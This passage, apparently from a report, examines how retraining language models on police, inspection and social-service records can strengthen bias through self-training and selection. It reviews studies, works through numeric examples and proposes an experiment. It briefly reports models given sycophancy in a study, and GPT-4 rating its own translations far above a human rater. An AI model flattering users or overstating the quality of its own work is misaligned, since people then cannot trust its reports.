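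One of the closest cases is Jiu'an, a model that China's Ministry of Emergency Management launched in March 2025. It is based on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. An official said the ministry had trained Jiu'an on "technical documents, regulations, and case studies", China Daily (2025) reported. During a safety inspection, an officer can photograph a site, and the model identifies possible hazards, finds the relevant law and suggests remedies.

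The phrase "case studies" might refer to past inspections, or only to accidents written up for teaching. If the ministry does train Jiu'an on inspection records and adds new records at each upgrade, a feedback loop could form. Hazards that the model detects easily would enter the records more often than those it misses, and the next version would learn to detect the same ones.

The Shanghai tender is also unclear on this point. Staff would label a few incidents to test the system, producing correct and incorrect examples for a seven-billion-parameter model to learn from. That could mean fine-tuning the model or just putting the examples in a prompt. The tender also calls for a fine-tuned model to answer questions using retrieved police information, but does not specify the training data. The tender is a specification, so it does not prove that anyone built the system.

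Vendors may fine-tune models without the public knowing. In RTI's *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026), a recorded discussion of report-writing tools, Anthony Berghammer says that each vendor has its own background prompts and may use data to fine-tune its model for policing. He names no vendor or data set, but his remark gives an assessor reason to ask the vendor, as well as the agency, about fine-tuning.

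Researchers have fine-tuned models on police records more openly. Kennesaw State University received about 196,000 police reports, of which social workers had labelled 300. Its researchers fine-tuned two small models, Mistral-7B and TinyLlama, to tag reports with categories such as "Mental Health" and "Substance Abuse". The models also give a reason for each tag, which the researchers suggest could help train human analysts. That could create a feedback loop that is hard to see, because analysts who had learned from the model would tend to repeat its judgements, and anyone training the next model would mistake their labels for independent human ones.

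These examples reveal little about tax agencies. GAO counted 126 uses of AI at the IRS, but the count does not show how many involve language models or what data they were trained on. An agency may also use AI in ways that its inventory does not list. The US Justice Department acknowledges that its own inventory is incomplete, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*.

### Fine-tuning a model to label British police logs

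In *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability*, Relins and Birks (2026) describe in detail how they fine-tuned a language model on police records. They wanted to estimate how many police incidents involve mental ill health, substance misuse, alcohol dependence or homelessness. A British police force gave them 2,977 incident logs covering three months in one area. Control room operators and officers had written the logs as events unfolded.

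The logs were too sensitive to send to an outside company's model, and the secure computer available could run only small ones. Relins and Birks chose Meta's Llama 3 models, which struggled to follow the instructions. They therefore used a larger model to teach the smaller ones:

1. GPT-4o-mini, a model from OpenAI, labelled signs of vulnerability in stop reports that Boston's police department had made public.
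2. This produced 10,000 training examples, with 2,000 for each type of vulnerability and 2,000 that showed none.
3. Relins and Birks used the examples to train LoRA adapters, small sets of added parameters that change how a model behaves but leave its original weights alone. The version of Llama with eight billion parameters worked best.
4. That model read the British logs in segments of up to 400 words. It quoted any evidence of each vulnerability and rated it strong, moderate or weak. It did this five times per segment, for a total of 77,000 classifications.

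When the model found no evidence, it usually gave the same answer in all five runs, but its ratings were much less stable when it did find some. Only about half to two thirds of the segments it most often rated strong received that rating every time. It rated some segments as having no evidence on one run and strong evidence on another. Relins and Birks dropped the finer ratings and sorted the results into no evidence, uncertain and strong evidence.

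A human reviewer then checked 250 segments and agreed with more than 96% of the "no evidence" labels for every type of vulnerability. The "strong evidence" labels were nearly all correct too, except for substance misuse, where the reviewer accepted only 16 of 34. The uncertain group contained the most mistakes. The model had treated hotel stays as homelessness, hospital visits as mental ill health and drinking as drug use.

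Relins and Birks used the review to estimate how often each label was wrong, then adjusted the totals for all the logs. They repeated the calculation 10,000 times with random resamples of the reviewed segments to see how uncertain the results were.

| Type of vulnerability | Logs with any evidence, according to the model | Corrected estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental ill health | 29.4% | 22.9% | 19.4–26.7% |
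| Substance misuse | 12.8% | 5.0% | 3.7–6.5% |
| Alcohol dependence | 11.9% | 8.2% | 6.3–10.3% |
| Homelessness | 9.7% | 2.9% | 2.1–4.0% |

The correction works for totals but not for individual logs. The model found signs of homelessness in 290 logs. The corrected estimate is about 87, but the calculation does not show which 87. Relins and Birks therefore advise against using the labels to flag or prioritise individual cases, even after several runs.

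The excess labels may come from asking a language model to judge ambiguous evidence, rather than from fine-tuning. In an earlier study of the Boston reports, Relins, Birks and a colleague found similar over-labelling by several models that they had not fine-tuned. The new estimates depend on one reviewer and one police area, so the exact rates might differ elsewhere.

The police force had its own flags for three of the vulnerabilities, but these were not a reliable check. Operators had flagged 358 incidents for mental ill health. The model found no evidence of it in 121 of those, and strong evidence in 220 incidents without the flag. When Relins and Birks read some of the mismatched logs, they found flags on prank calls and traffic incidents, and no flag on logs that named a mental health condition or described self-harm. Some flags may reflect information from other police systems, and busy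 operators may not apply them consistently. If a force fine-tuned a model on its flags, the model would learn to predict when operators add one, much as Chicago's model learned which inspectors issue citations.

This study did not involve a feedback loop. The training examples came from another country, the researchers trained the adapter once, and they ran the analysis in a university's secure research environment. A loop could form if the force stored the labels with its logs and used them to train a later model. That model would learn from data that overstated the frequency of homelessness more than threefold. Experiments on repeated training would be needed to find out whether the error would then grow or merely persist.

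Models can also write training texts. Liu, Sun and Yuan (2025), in *Automatic analysis of alarm embedded with large language model in police robot*, used a language model to expand a small set of texts about calls to the police, and they knew which texts the model had written. If a police force uses AI to draft its reports, people who later train a model on them may not know which ones AI drafted.

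### Police reports that a language model drafted

Axon, which supplies body cameras to police, sells a product called Draft One that writes reports from the cameras' audio. Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for Axon, describe such a system in *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs*. At the time, 326 police agencies were testing it. Speech recognition software transcribes the recording, and a language model with a detailed prompt turns the transcript into a draft. The draft contains marked gaps for missing information, and the officer must edit every one and sign the report before submitting it. The officer also enters the type of incident and the severity of any charge, but the model does not use these details when writing the draft.

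The system does not need training on agency records, but the reports it helps write become new records. If the agency or a vendor later fine-tunes the drafting model on those reports, or retrieves them as examples for it, their wording feeds back into new reports. Kulkarni and colleagues do not mention either practice, so this part of the loop is an inference.

Some evidence suggests that the tool changes how reports read. In a blind comparison of 113 pairs of reports, 24 experts gave those written with the tool higher average scores for terminology (4.20 against 3.97) and coherence (4.05 against 3.75). Scores for completeness, neutrality and objectivity were about the same. Clearer reports are useful, but a model trained on them would learn the drafting model's vocabulary along with the officers'. Average scores also don't show whether the tool makes more mistakes in some places than in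 others.

Kulkarni and colleagues note that traffic noise and overlapping voices can cause transcription errors. Suppose a force records 1,000 encounters on noisy streets and 1,000 on quiet ones, and someone shouts in 50 of each. The drafts wrongly mention shouting in another 100 encounters on the noisy streets and 20 on the quiet ones. Officers catch four in five of these errors, so the filed reports mention shouting 70 times on noisy streets and 54 times on quiet ones. That is about 30% more on the noisy streets, although shouting was equally common on both. If a later model treats shouting as a sign of trouble and recommends more patrols on the noisy streets, the errors will also affect where officers patrol.

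An error in a draft can also change the outcome of a case. Calder and colleagues describe how a model might add a false detail to a witness statement, making a weak case look stronger and leading to a charge. A later model trained on charging decisions would receive both the false detail and a charge that seemed to confirm it. Police in Hertfordshire, England, have already tested a tool that drafts witness statements.

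Drafting tools could also strengthen a feedback loop in separate forecasting software. Officers reported that Axon's system saved them about 22 minutes per report, so an officer who writes four reports in a shift would save nearly an hour and a half. If officers spend that time patrolling areas chosen from a forecast, they will probably discover more incidents there, and those incidents may enter the data for the next forecast.

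An assessor may struggle to separate the model's words from the officer's in old reports. Techdirt reported that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found this was often impossible with Draft One. The date a force adopted the tool is a rough dividing line. The force could train later models only on reports from before that date, which would keep out the model's wording, but the training data would get older and older.

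## Judging whether retraining a language model strengthens bias

Retraining can strengthen a language model's bias through two processes that people often confuse. In self-training, a model learns from text or labels that it or a predecessor produced. A police force does this if it fine-tunes a drafting tool on reports that the tool helped to write. In selection, the model's output determines which cases officials examine, and therefore which outcomes the next model can learn from. Selection can strengthen bias even if people wrote every word of the new files and every violation in them is real.

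Self-training and selection need different remedies. A police force that removes all model-written text from its training data stops self-training, but it still has no outcomes for places where the model's predictions led it to send nobody. An agency that picks its inspections at random stops selection, but errors in model-written notes can still pass from one version of the model to the next. Selection falls under "ML model feedback loop" in the typology that Fybish and Susnjak take from Pagan and colleagues. Their example is a lender whose later data cover only the loans that its earlier predictions led it to approve.

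Nearly all the experiments on repeated fine-tuning of language models concern self-training, and the recent ones are less alarming than the early ones.

### Early experiments on self-training

Much of the worry about self-training comes from work on model collapse, in which a generative model gets worse as developers train it on the output of earlier models. Rare events tend to disappear from the output. But researchers disagree on what counts as collapse. *Position* (2025) finds eight definitions in the literature, some of them conflicting, and argues that the threat has become oversimplified.

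The effect of retraining depends a lot on what happens to the older data. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) contrasts two common procedures. Developers can add each round of generated text to the existing data or replace the existing data with it. Replacement can make a model drift ever further from the original data. An agency that retrained its drafting tool only on last quarter's reports would be using replacement.

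In a network of models that learn from one another, a model can train entirely on another's output without collapsing, provided that the other model gets its information only from stable sources (*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, 2026). This is a counterexample to the claim in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) that collapse is inevitable when a model trains on synthetic data alone. A stable source can still be inaccurate, so a model repeatedly retrained on the same skewed inspection files could avoid collapse and preserve the skew.

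Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, studied bias directly. In their set-up, people label m new cases in each round and the current model labels another k. Developers add both to the training data and retrain. If a newly trained model exaggerates the bias in its training data by at most δ, its bias can never exceed the true level by more than

(m + k) / m × δ

Suppose 10% of a police force's incident logs involve homelessness, and each new model applies that label to a share of logs 2 percentage points higher than the share in its training data. If the model labels 80% of new logs and people label the rest, the share eventually rises to 18% in the training data and 20% in the model's output. If the model labels half of them, its output settles at 14%. If people label no new logs, the formula gives no limit.

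Taori and Hashimoto assume that the human labels stay accurate and that the model doesn't influence which cases arrive. Their result therefore doesn't cover selection effects, and an agency can't use it to show that a model directing inspections is safe.

Their experiments show that the size of δ matters a lot. In one, a model labelled the people in photographs of activities such as cooking. Women made up about 70% of the people in the chosen categories, but the first model labelled 90% as female. After 16 rounds of retraining, the share labelled female had risen to 97% when the model supplied 80% of the new labels, and to 95% when it supplied half.

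The way a model picks its output also affects how much retraining changes it. Taori and Hashimoto repeatedly fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, to complete sentences. When the model sampled from likely continuations, the average number of quotation marks per text, a sign of repetitive writing, rose from 0.4 to 0.6 over 13 rounds. When it searched for the single most likely text, the average rose from 2.5 to 5.7. The share of toxic text did not change with sampling and fell by about three percentage points with searching.

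A labelling tool could have the same problem. Suppose 60% of a police force's ambiguous logs involve drug use and the model cannot identify which ones. If it gives each log the most likely label, it marks all of them as drug use, and the next model learns that such logs always involve drugs. Labelling a random 60% of the logs as drug use would keep the total correct, but no force should label individual people that way. The force could instead store the model's 60% estimate and keep it out of the training labels.

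Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification*, found a stronger effect in GPT-2. They fine-tuned it on 1,518 American news articles, split equally between left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets, and then trained ten more generations, each on the previous one's articles. A separate classifier judged 46.8% of GPT-2's articles to be right-leaning before fine-tuning, 53.7% after training on the real articles, and 67.6% at the peak in the sixth generation.

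Mixing a random 10% of the real articles into each round prevented collapse and lowered the right-leaning share to 41.9% by the tenth generation. When Wang and colleagues started with only centrist articles, mixing in real articles again prevented collapse, but the centrist share rose from 72.9% to 88.2%. They treat this as a failure to stop bias from growing, but it could also mean that the model was getting closer to the real articles, which were all centrist. Either way, real data did not make the model balanced, and an agency that mixes in old files will bring back whatever skew those files contain.

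The GPT-2 result is weak evidence about current models. GPT-2 is small, and Wang and colleagues generated text by always choosing its most likely next words, which Taori and Hashimoto had found to be the less stable method. By the tenth generation of the main run, a classifier trained on real news was classifying largely incoherent text.

### Newer models and the effect of starting again

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested whether such growth is typical. "Idempotent" means that repeating an operation changes nothing further. They gave models one of seven traits, including sycophancy, hopelessness, misanthropy and a superstitious belief in luck, then trained a series of models, each on its predecessor's output. The models came from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families and had up to 70 billion parameters.

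Another language model scored each trait from 1 to 100, using answers to 12 questions. Roe and colleagues counted a trait as amplified if its score in the fourth round or later was at least 15 points above that of the first model with the trait. They compared three methods:

- In supervised fine-tuning, the new model learns to imitate its predecessor's answers to questions.
- In document training, it learns from free-standing texts that its predecessor wrote.
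- In preference training, it learns from pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Roe and colleagues used direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

| Method | Model at the start of each round | What happened to the traits |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Original | Mostly persisted or faded |
| Document training | Original | Amplified in 12 of 270 trials |
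| Document training | Previous round's | No significant amplification |
| Preference training | Previous round's | Grew strongly for two traits, moderately for one and very slightly for another |
| Preference training | Original | Mostly did not grow |

Traits rarely grew under supervised fine-tuning, and when they did, the growth usually did not recur after small changes or reruns. The luck trait grew with 24 starting examples and 30 or 40 new examples per round, but with 26 starting examples it almost vanished by the sixth round. Roe and colleagues also reran several of the cases in which a trait had grown. When they kept the same first model and changed only the random choices that followed, the trait grew again in 43 of 170 runs. When they retrained the first model as well, it grew in one of 170. With 250 or 1,000 examples per round, traits tended to stay steady.

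Preference training behaves differently because it pushes the model in one direction. The preferred answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones usually from the original, so every round moved the model further from where it began. If each round moves a trait five points, then after ten rounds a model that always continues from the last version has moved 50 points, while one that always restarts from the original has moved five. Actual growth was less regular, but restarting removed most of it. In the one restarted set-up where a trait grew, it stopped growing after the second round.

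An agency that fine-tuned a drafting tool on supervisors' choices between two drafts would be using preference training, but there is no public evidence that any agency does this. Calder and colleagues warn that a model could reproduce victim-blaming language from officers' statements, and that bias could enter offenders' risk assessments when a model fills in the forms. If supervisors regularly preferred drafts with that familiar language, and each update started from the previous version of the model, Roe and colleagues' results suggest that the language could become more common.

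Having the model pick its own best drafts instead would bias the selection. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, asked models to revise their translations repeatedly and score the results. On a 25-point scale, GPT-4 rated its first translations from Yoruba 8.1 points higher than a human rater did. After ten revisions the gap was 14.6 points, although the human rater saw no measurable improvement. Accurate outside feedback reduced this overrating. Xu and colleagues did not retrain the models, so their results are evidence about choosing training examples, not about the effects of training on them.

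An agency can draw only limited conclusions from Roe and colleagues' study, partly because its threshold for amplification is high. An agency should care if a drafting tool became ten points more inclined to describe people as aggressive, but that change would fall below the threshold. The study also measures general personality traits, whereas an agency needs to know whether a model treats similar people or places differently.

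In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained a small model, with half a billion parameters, on 27,752 short human-written biographies from 28 professions. They then retrained it for five rounds on biographies it had written and tested it on real ones. Their main score measures how unevenly the model recognises men's and women's professions, with zero meaning no gap. It was 13.2 after training on the human-written biographies.

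In one version, the model completed biographies from their real opening words, so roughly half of each text was still human-written. The gap score rose to 19.4 when each round continued from the previous round's model, and to 17.9 when each round restarted from an earlier model. With restarting, most of the increase came in the first round. In another version, the model wrote whole biographies after seeing three examples. The final gap was larger with restarting (18.9) than without it (13.5), but by then the model that never restarted had become worse at recognising professions in general.

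These results are evidence against treating restarts as a cure. The model got better at predicting its own training text while the gender gap grew, so this common quality check can mislead. However, the model is far smaller than most of those in Roe and colleagues' study, and the main results give one figure per round with no margin of error. Some of the increase may also come from extra training of any sort, since the initial round on human-written biographies had already raised the score from 10.3 to 13.2.

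Self-training can strengthen a model's bias, but it doesn't necessarily do so. The risk is greatest when an agency keeps updating the same model on preferences that favour the model's recent output. Restarting from the original model usually reduces this risk, but the agency should still compare every version's results for each group on the same human-written cases.

### What a model learns from North and South

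None of these experiments used a model to select which cases people examined. To see how selection affects the results, suppose an agency fine-tunes a language model on files from two districts, North and South. Each district has 1,000 businesses, 10% of which break the rules. Inspectors found 30 violations in 300 random visits to North and 10 in 100 random visits to South.

Suppose each training file ends with the words "violation" or "compliant", and the model learns to predict that ending. If a share p of the files that look alike to the model end in "violation", and the model gives that ending a probability q, its average loss is

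−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

This is smallest when q equals p, so the model learns the proportion in its files, whether or not that proportion is true of the district. The proportion in the files depends on which files the agency includes and how it labels them.

| Files used for fine-tuning | Rate learned for North | Rate learned for South |
|---|---|---|
| All businesses, with uninspected ones marked compliant | 30 / 1,000 = 3% | 10 / 1,000 = 1% |
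| Inspected businesses only | 30 / 300 = 10% | 10 / 100 = 10% |
| Inspected businesses, but half of North's clean visits have no file | 30 / 165 = 18% | 10 / 100 = 10% |
| Inspected businesses, but a tenth of North's clean visits carry the wrong label | 57 / 300 = 19% | 10 / 100 = 10% |

A model trained on all the files learns the share of all businesses, visited or not, where inspectors find a violation, which is the true violation rate multiplied by the chance of a visit. If the agency then divides visits in proportion to the predictions, North again gets 300 of the next 400, and the skew persists exactly as it did with a simple count. If the agency instead sends all 400 visits to the district with the higher prediction and retrains on that round, the learned rates become 4% for North and zero for the other district.

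Using only inspected files removes this error, and an agency should at least do that. But the loop can come back in several ways.

Retraining can strengthen bias if the agency ranks districts by predicted violation rate and sends every inspector to the highest. Suppose inspectors find violations in 10% of visits to South on average. In any 100 visits, there is about a one in five chance that they find seven or fewer, in which case the model learns a rate of 7% or less. The agency will then probably send everyone to North and get no new files from South that could correct the mistake. Keeping old files makes this worse because the model continues to learn from them that South is safer. If the agency discarded them, the model's prediction for South would depend on South's similarity to North and on what the model learned before fine-tuning, and it might be more accurate.

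Ranking individual businesses causes a subtler problem, which can arise even if every district gets its fair share of visits. Suppose the model gives high scores to businesses whose files mention pests, because past inspectors often wrote about them. Inspectors visit those businesses and find more pests. Kitchens that mislabel allergens get fewer visits, so the new files contain fewer examples of that violation for a model to learn from.

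Missing labels can also bring the feedback loop back, as the third row of the table shows. Inspectors have to document a violation, but a clean visit may leave only a tick on a form, which gives a language model no text to train on. If busy inspectors in North write up only half of their 270 clean visits, the violation rate in North's files is 18%. If the agency divided its next 400 visits in proportion to the model's predictions, about 258 would go to North. Inspectors there would still be busier than those in South and might keep skipping the notes, so the next round of files could repeat the error. An assessor can check for this by comparing the number of training files with the number of visits in each district.

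Officials' wording can have a similar effect. Suppose inspectors in North describe a dirty floor as "grease build-up, likely pest risk", while those in South write "floor needs cleaning". A language model that turns these notes into labels may count the first as a violation and ignore the second. The last row of the table covers the case where the model wrongly counts 27 of North's 270 clean visits as violations. Relins and Birks found this kind of error in the British police logs, where their model often mistook ambiguous evidence for a sign of vulnerability.

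A fixed checklist that inspectors complete separately from the written note would provide a better training label. Inspectors would still differ in strictness, as Chicago's do, but differences in how they write would no longer affect the recorded violations.

### An audit using social service case notes

Fine-tuning need not always increase disparities if the content of the files matters this much. Lee, Nwankwo and Zhou (2026) tested this in *Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction*, using records from a nonprofit that helps homeless people. The records covered 471 clients whom outreach workers saw at least once a month from 2019 to 2021. The models predicted the best housing each client reached by 2021: none, a temporary placement such as a hospital, a shelter or transitional housing, or permanent supportive housing.

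Lee and colleagues gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model each client's basic details, such as age range, race, gender and earlier housing. In some versions, they added a language model's summary of the outreach workers' notes. For each housing outcome, they measured how far the rate of correct predictions for each race and gender group differed from the overall rate. For comparison, they trained a conventional random forest on the basic details.

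| Model | Accuracy | Average gap (percentage points) | Largest gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model without fine-tuning | 23.2% | 1.2 | 11.2 |
| The same, with note summaries | 30.8% | 3.9 | 10.9 |
| Random forest | 61.2% | 7.1 | 17.4 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 70.2% | 7.1 | 20.9 |
| Fine-tuned, with note summaries | 68.6% | 2.1 | 9.7 |
| Fine-tuned, with note summaries and a prompt stressing earlier housing | 68.6% | 6.0 | 47.0 |

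Without the notes, fine-tuning widened the gaps. But this comparison makes the original model look better than it was, because a model that is wrong about more than three quarters of clients has little room to be right about one group much more often than another. The random forest had the same average gap as the fine-tuned model, so the gap seems to come from predicting with these basic details rather than from anything specific to language models.

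With the notes, fine-tuning more than doubled accuracy and slightly reduced both gaps. Lee and colleagues suggest that the notes supply context that the basic details lack. But a prompt stressing the client's earlier housing, the most useful single predictor, raised the largest gap to 47 points and left accuracy unchanged. Lee and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuned model had already learned how to weigh the details, and that the prompt upset this balance. An agency that tells its model to focus on a business's past violations might have a similar problem.

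The sample is too small for firm conclusions. Lee and colleagues set aside 15% of the clients for testing, or about 71 people. The data contain roughly four men for every woman, so the test probably included about 14 women, spread over four housing outcomes. A different prediction for one or two of them could change a gap between men and women by many percentage points. The drop in accuracy from 70.2% to 68.6% means that the model got about one more client wrong.

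The audit also does not test a feedback loop, because Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the model only once and its predictions did not affect anyone's housing. The researchers had outcomes for every client in the sample, whereas an enforcement agency has none for the cases it never examined. The audit is evidence against the claim that fine-tuning on case notes must widen disparities, but it cannot show how disparities would change over several rounds of retraining.

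### How much of the policing evidence carries over

The argument about selection applies to any model, because neither a simple formula nor a language model can learn from outcomes that were never recorded. The risk that the urn model shows for agencies that follow their own counts therefore also exists whenever a language model's score decides where officials go.

The speed of a feedback loop in one system does not predict its speed in another. In the Baltimore simulation, it differed even among simple methods that used the same crime records, and Semsar and colleagues found that bias could subside and then intensify again. The number of days in which PredPol drifted therefore should not be applied to a language model.

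Knowledge from pretraining, the general training that a language model receives before any fine-tuning, could weaken a loop. A model that has read food safety manuals may recognise a dangerous kitchen in South even if the agency has few files from there. To see how much this could help, suppose the agency makes the mistake of marking uninspected businesses as compliant, but the model's general knowledge counts for as much as 200 extra files in each district, with violations in 10% of them. The calculation becomes:

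- For North, (30 + 20) / 1,200, or about 4.2%.
- For South, (10 + 20) / 1,200, or 2.5%.

The agency would now make 250 of its next 400 inspection visits in North instead of 300. If it retrained the original model each time on the latest round, the next split would be 225 to 175, and North's excess over an even split would keep halving with each round. General knowledge would work much like accurate reports from the public in the urn model.

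But pretraining is not necessarily independent of the loop, even though it happens outside it, because the model may have learned from news about raids in North or from published inspection results. Suppose the same 200 imaginary files per district contain 30 violations for North and 10 for South. The calculation then gives 5% for North and 1.7% for South, and the split stays at 300 to 100 indefinitely. Before the agency does any fine-tuning, an assessor could have the original model rate files that differ only in their address. If it already rates one district higher, restarting from it will bring that bias back every time.

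More detailed text could also help. A place-based system such as PredPol uses little more than when and where the police recorded a crime. A language model can distinguish a resident's complaint from an officer's discovery, or a broken refrigerator from a missing form, if the records include those details. The social service audit somewhat supports this, because the notes narrowed the gaps. The benefit would be smaller if officials wrote fuller notes in the places they visited most.

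Prose also makes bias harder to remove. An agency can delete the district, race and nationality fields from a table, but a written file may still contain a street name, a surname, a remark about an interpreter or a particular inspector's habitual phrases. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of extra policing in a neighbourhood with many immigrants. A model trained on the resulting records could learn to link crime with the neighbourhood, or with any sign that someone is an immigrant. If it learns the second link, it could be biased against immigrants even in places the police had never over-patrolled.

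A language model can also give reasons, which a map of squares cannot. An inspector who reads that a restaurant's cold store "may be failing" will probably check it carefully and may find a real fault. But the inspector might have missed the same fault in a restaurant that came without a warning, so the next model will learn that restaurants of the flagged type have more faults. A persuasive reason may also discourage a supervisor from rejecting a weak lead. Both effects are inferences, and the experiments on repeated fine-tuning do not test them because no officials act on the output.

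### An experiment to separate the two processes

No published study appears to have tracked a language model through repeated retraining on enforcement records. The Baltimore simulation used simple forecasting methods, and the studies that repeatedly fine-tuned language models used life advice, news and biographies. A direct test would need enforcement records, several rounds of retraining, and a way to vary self-training and selection separately.

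Researchers could test much of this without a field trial. An agency that routinely inspects every business of a given type, as Chicago does with restaurants, already has an outcome for each one. Researchers could hide the outcomes, let a model choose which businesses to "inspect", and reveal only the results for those. They would then fine-tune the model on the revealed files and repeat the process, running four versions of the experiment to separate the effects.

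| How researchers choose the cases | People write the notes | The model drafts the notes |
|---|---|---|
| At random | Neither process | Self-training only |
| By the model's ranking | Selection only | Both processes |

Each version should use the same number of files per round and start from the same skew, such as 300 files from North and 100 from South. Researchers should run every version twice, once training each round from the previous round's model and once from the original model. Comparing the results with those of a simple model based on violations per visit would show whether the language model makes the loop better or worse.

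A single run of each version would not be enough, because Roe and colleagues could rarely reproduce the growth they had seen. Ten runs of all eight combinations over ten rounds would require 800 fine-tuned models, which is many, but Roe and colleagues evaluated more than 1,000.

After each round, the researchers should compare the model's predictions with the true outcomes for a random set of businesses that never enters the training data. Testing on the businesses chosen for inspection would hide the error they are looking for. They should record the predicted rate for each district and group, each one's share of visits, and the number of violations the model misses. If the gap between predictions and outcomes grows when the model chooses the cases but not when it only drafts the notes, filtering out model-written text will not solve the problem.

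Replaying old inspections cannot show whether the model's reasons change what inspectors find. To test that, an agency would have to give inspectors the written reason on a random selection of visits and only the address on the rest. If inspectors find violations on 10% of visits without a reason and 13% with one, the trial would need about 1,800 visits of each type to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Researchers could then add an effect of that size to the replay and see how far it shifts the model over ten rounds.

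## Checking the records against data the agency did not select

Few agencies could run that experiment, because most know outcomes only for the cases they chose to examine. To find what their records miss, an assessor needs a measure of violations that does not depend on those choices.

### What makes data external

Data count as external here if the agency's choice of where to look did not determine what they contain. To test this, an assessor can ask whether the dataset would have been different if the agency had sent its officials to different places last year.

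Who owns a dataset is a poor guide to whether the agency's enforcement choices shaped it. Car insurers are independent of the police, but they typically charge drivers more after a speeding ticket, so their prices partly reflect whom officers stopped. *High-Frequency Location Data Show That Race Affects the Likelihood of Being Stopped* (List, Brandon and colleagues, 2023) gives this example and makes a similar point about reoffending. Figures on repeat offenders cover only people whom the authorities caught again, so they reflect both how often people reoffend and how heavily police watch them.

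A dataset can also be external for one comparison but not for another. A speed camera records speeding cars regardless of who is driving, but officials decide where to put it. Its records are therefore external for comparing drivers on the same road, but not for comparing roads. *The racial composition of road users, traffic citations, and police stops* (Xu, Smart and colleagues, 2024) found that in Chicago, camera citations matched the racial mix of drivers on roads with cameras better than police stops did.

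Outside data help to separate the true violation rate from the chance that the agency finds a violation. In the example of North and South, inspectors recorded violations at 3% of all businesses in North and 1% in South. If an outside source puts the true rate at 10% in both, inspectors found 30% of the violations in North and 10% of those in South, and differences in enforcement explain the whole gap. The outside source can be incomplete, as long as it picks up the same share of violations in each district. If it picks up half in both, it will show 5% and 5%, and the districts will still correctly appear equal. If it picks up half in North but a quarter in South, it will show 5% and 2.5%, and North will wrongly appear to have twice South's violation rate.

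| Outside source | What it can add | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Victim surveys | Crimes that nobody told the police about | Samples are small, and offences without a victim are missing |
| Reports from the public | Incidents in places officials seldom visit | Some people are less willing to report than others |
| Phone or vehicle location data | Behaviour when no official is watching | They cover some people and few kinds of violation |
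| Records from other bodies | Facts that the agency had no part in recording | They have gaps, and some derive from enforcement |
| Labels written by outsiders | A judgement independent of the official's | They cover only cases that officials recorded |

Gaps in another body's records can do harm. Missing details in birth records, for instance, may add to the racial gap in tax audits.

### Surveys and calls from the public

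Victim surveys pass the test easily, because interviewers contact a sample of households whether or not the police have ever been there. They also show how much crime the police never hear about. *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025) reports that U.S. police learned of about 48% of violent crimes and 30% of property crimes that year. The share was 75% for car theft but 25% for most other thefts from households. A model trained on calls from the public would therefore overestimate how common car theft is, relative to those other thefts, by a factor of about three.

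If the model decides where officers go, differences in reporting between places distort its predictions more than differences in reporting between types of crime, as the Bogotá simulation and the urn formula showed. A survey could correct for this, but it would have to be large. If 10% of residents in one district and 11% in another were victims of crime each year, a survey would need to interview nearly 15,000 people in each district to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The main version of the American survey reached 109,341 people in 2024, enough for about seven districts. Estimates exist for the 22 most populous states, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Criminal victimization statistics for the 22 largest U.S. states now available* (2025), but statewide figures are far too broad for checking a patrol map.

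Small samples also make the corrections vary widely from year to year. Tapp and Coen put the share of robberies reported to police at 42% in 2023 and 73% in 2024. An agency that used these shares to scale up its robbery count would have multiplied it by 2.4 one year and by 1.4 the next. The difference is statistically significant, but a change that large in one year is probably partly due to chance, especially as only half the usual sample answered the main questionnaire in 2024.

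In the 2025 National Crime Victimization Survey (NCVS), half the sample answered the old questionnaire and half answered a redesigned one, and the estimated crime rates depended on which version was used. The old version gave a rate of 23.3 violent crimes per 1,000 people and the new one gave 28.7, according to Truman and Tapp (2026), in *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025*. The robbery rate was 2.2 in both, but the rate of rape and sexual assault was 2.0 in the old version and 3.2 in the new one. Asher (2026), in *The National Crime Victimization Survey For 2025 Is Out*, notes that the gap was generally larger for crimes that often go unreported.

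In 2025 only 53% of households eligible for the survey completed an interview, and two months of interviews were missing because government funding lapsed. Neither problem depends on where the police patrol, so the survey is still external, but it can still be wrong. If people who distrust the authorities avoid government interviewers as well as the police, the survey and the call records will miss the same victims, and agreement between the two won't show that either is complete.

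### Comparing speeding with speeding tickets

For some violations, a phone can measure behaviour directly. *High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding* (Aggarwal et al., 2025, *Science*) uses such measurements to separate how people drive from how police treat them.

Police records alone cannot show whether two groups of drivers behave differently or whether officers treat them differently. Suppose 1,000 white and 1,000 minority drivers behave identically. In each group, 100 drive 10 miles per hour over the limit and 20 drive 25 over. Officers stop everyone going 25 over, plus 30 of the minority drivers going 10 over. The records then show 50 minority drivers and 20 white ones, so a model trained on them would rate minority drivers as 2.5 times as likely to speed. An analyst who looked only at the stopped drivers could also wrongly conclude that officers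 treated minority drivers more leniently. If fines depended only on speed, the minority drivers would receive smaller fines on average, because they averaged 16 over and the white drivers averaged 25.

Aggarwal and colleagues avoided both mistakes by starting with everyone on the road. Drivers for Lyft, a ride-hailing company, have to use a smartphone that shares their location. The researchers worked as follows:

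1. They took 19.4 million location readings from 222,838 Lyft drivers in Florida and calculated each driver's speed from the distance between readings 10 seconds apart.
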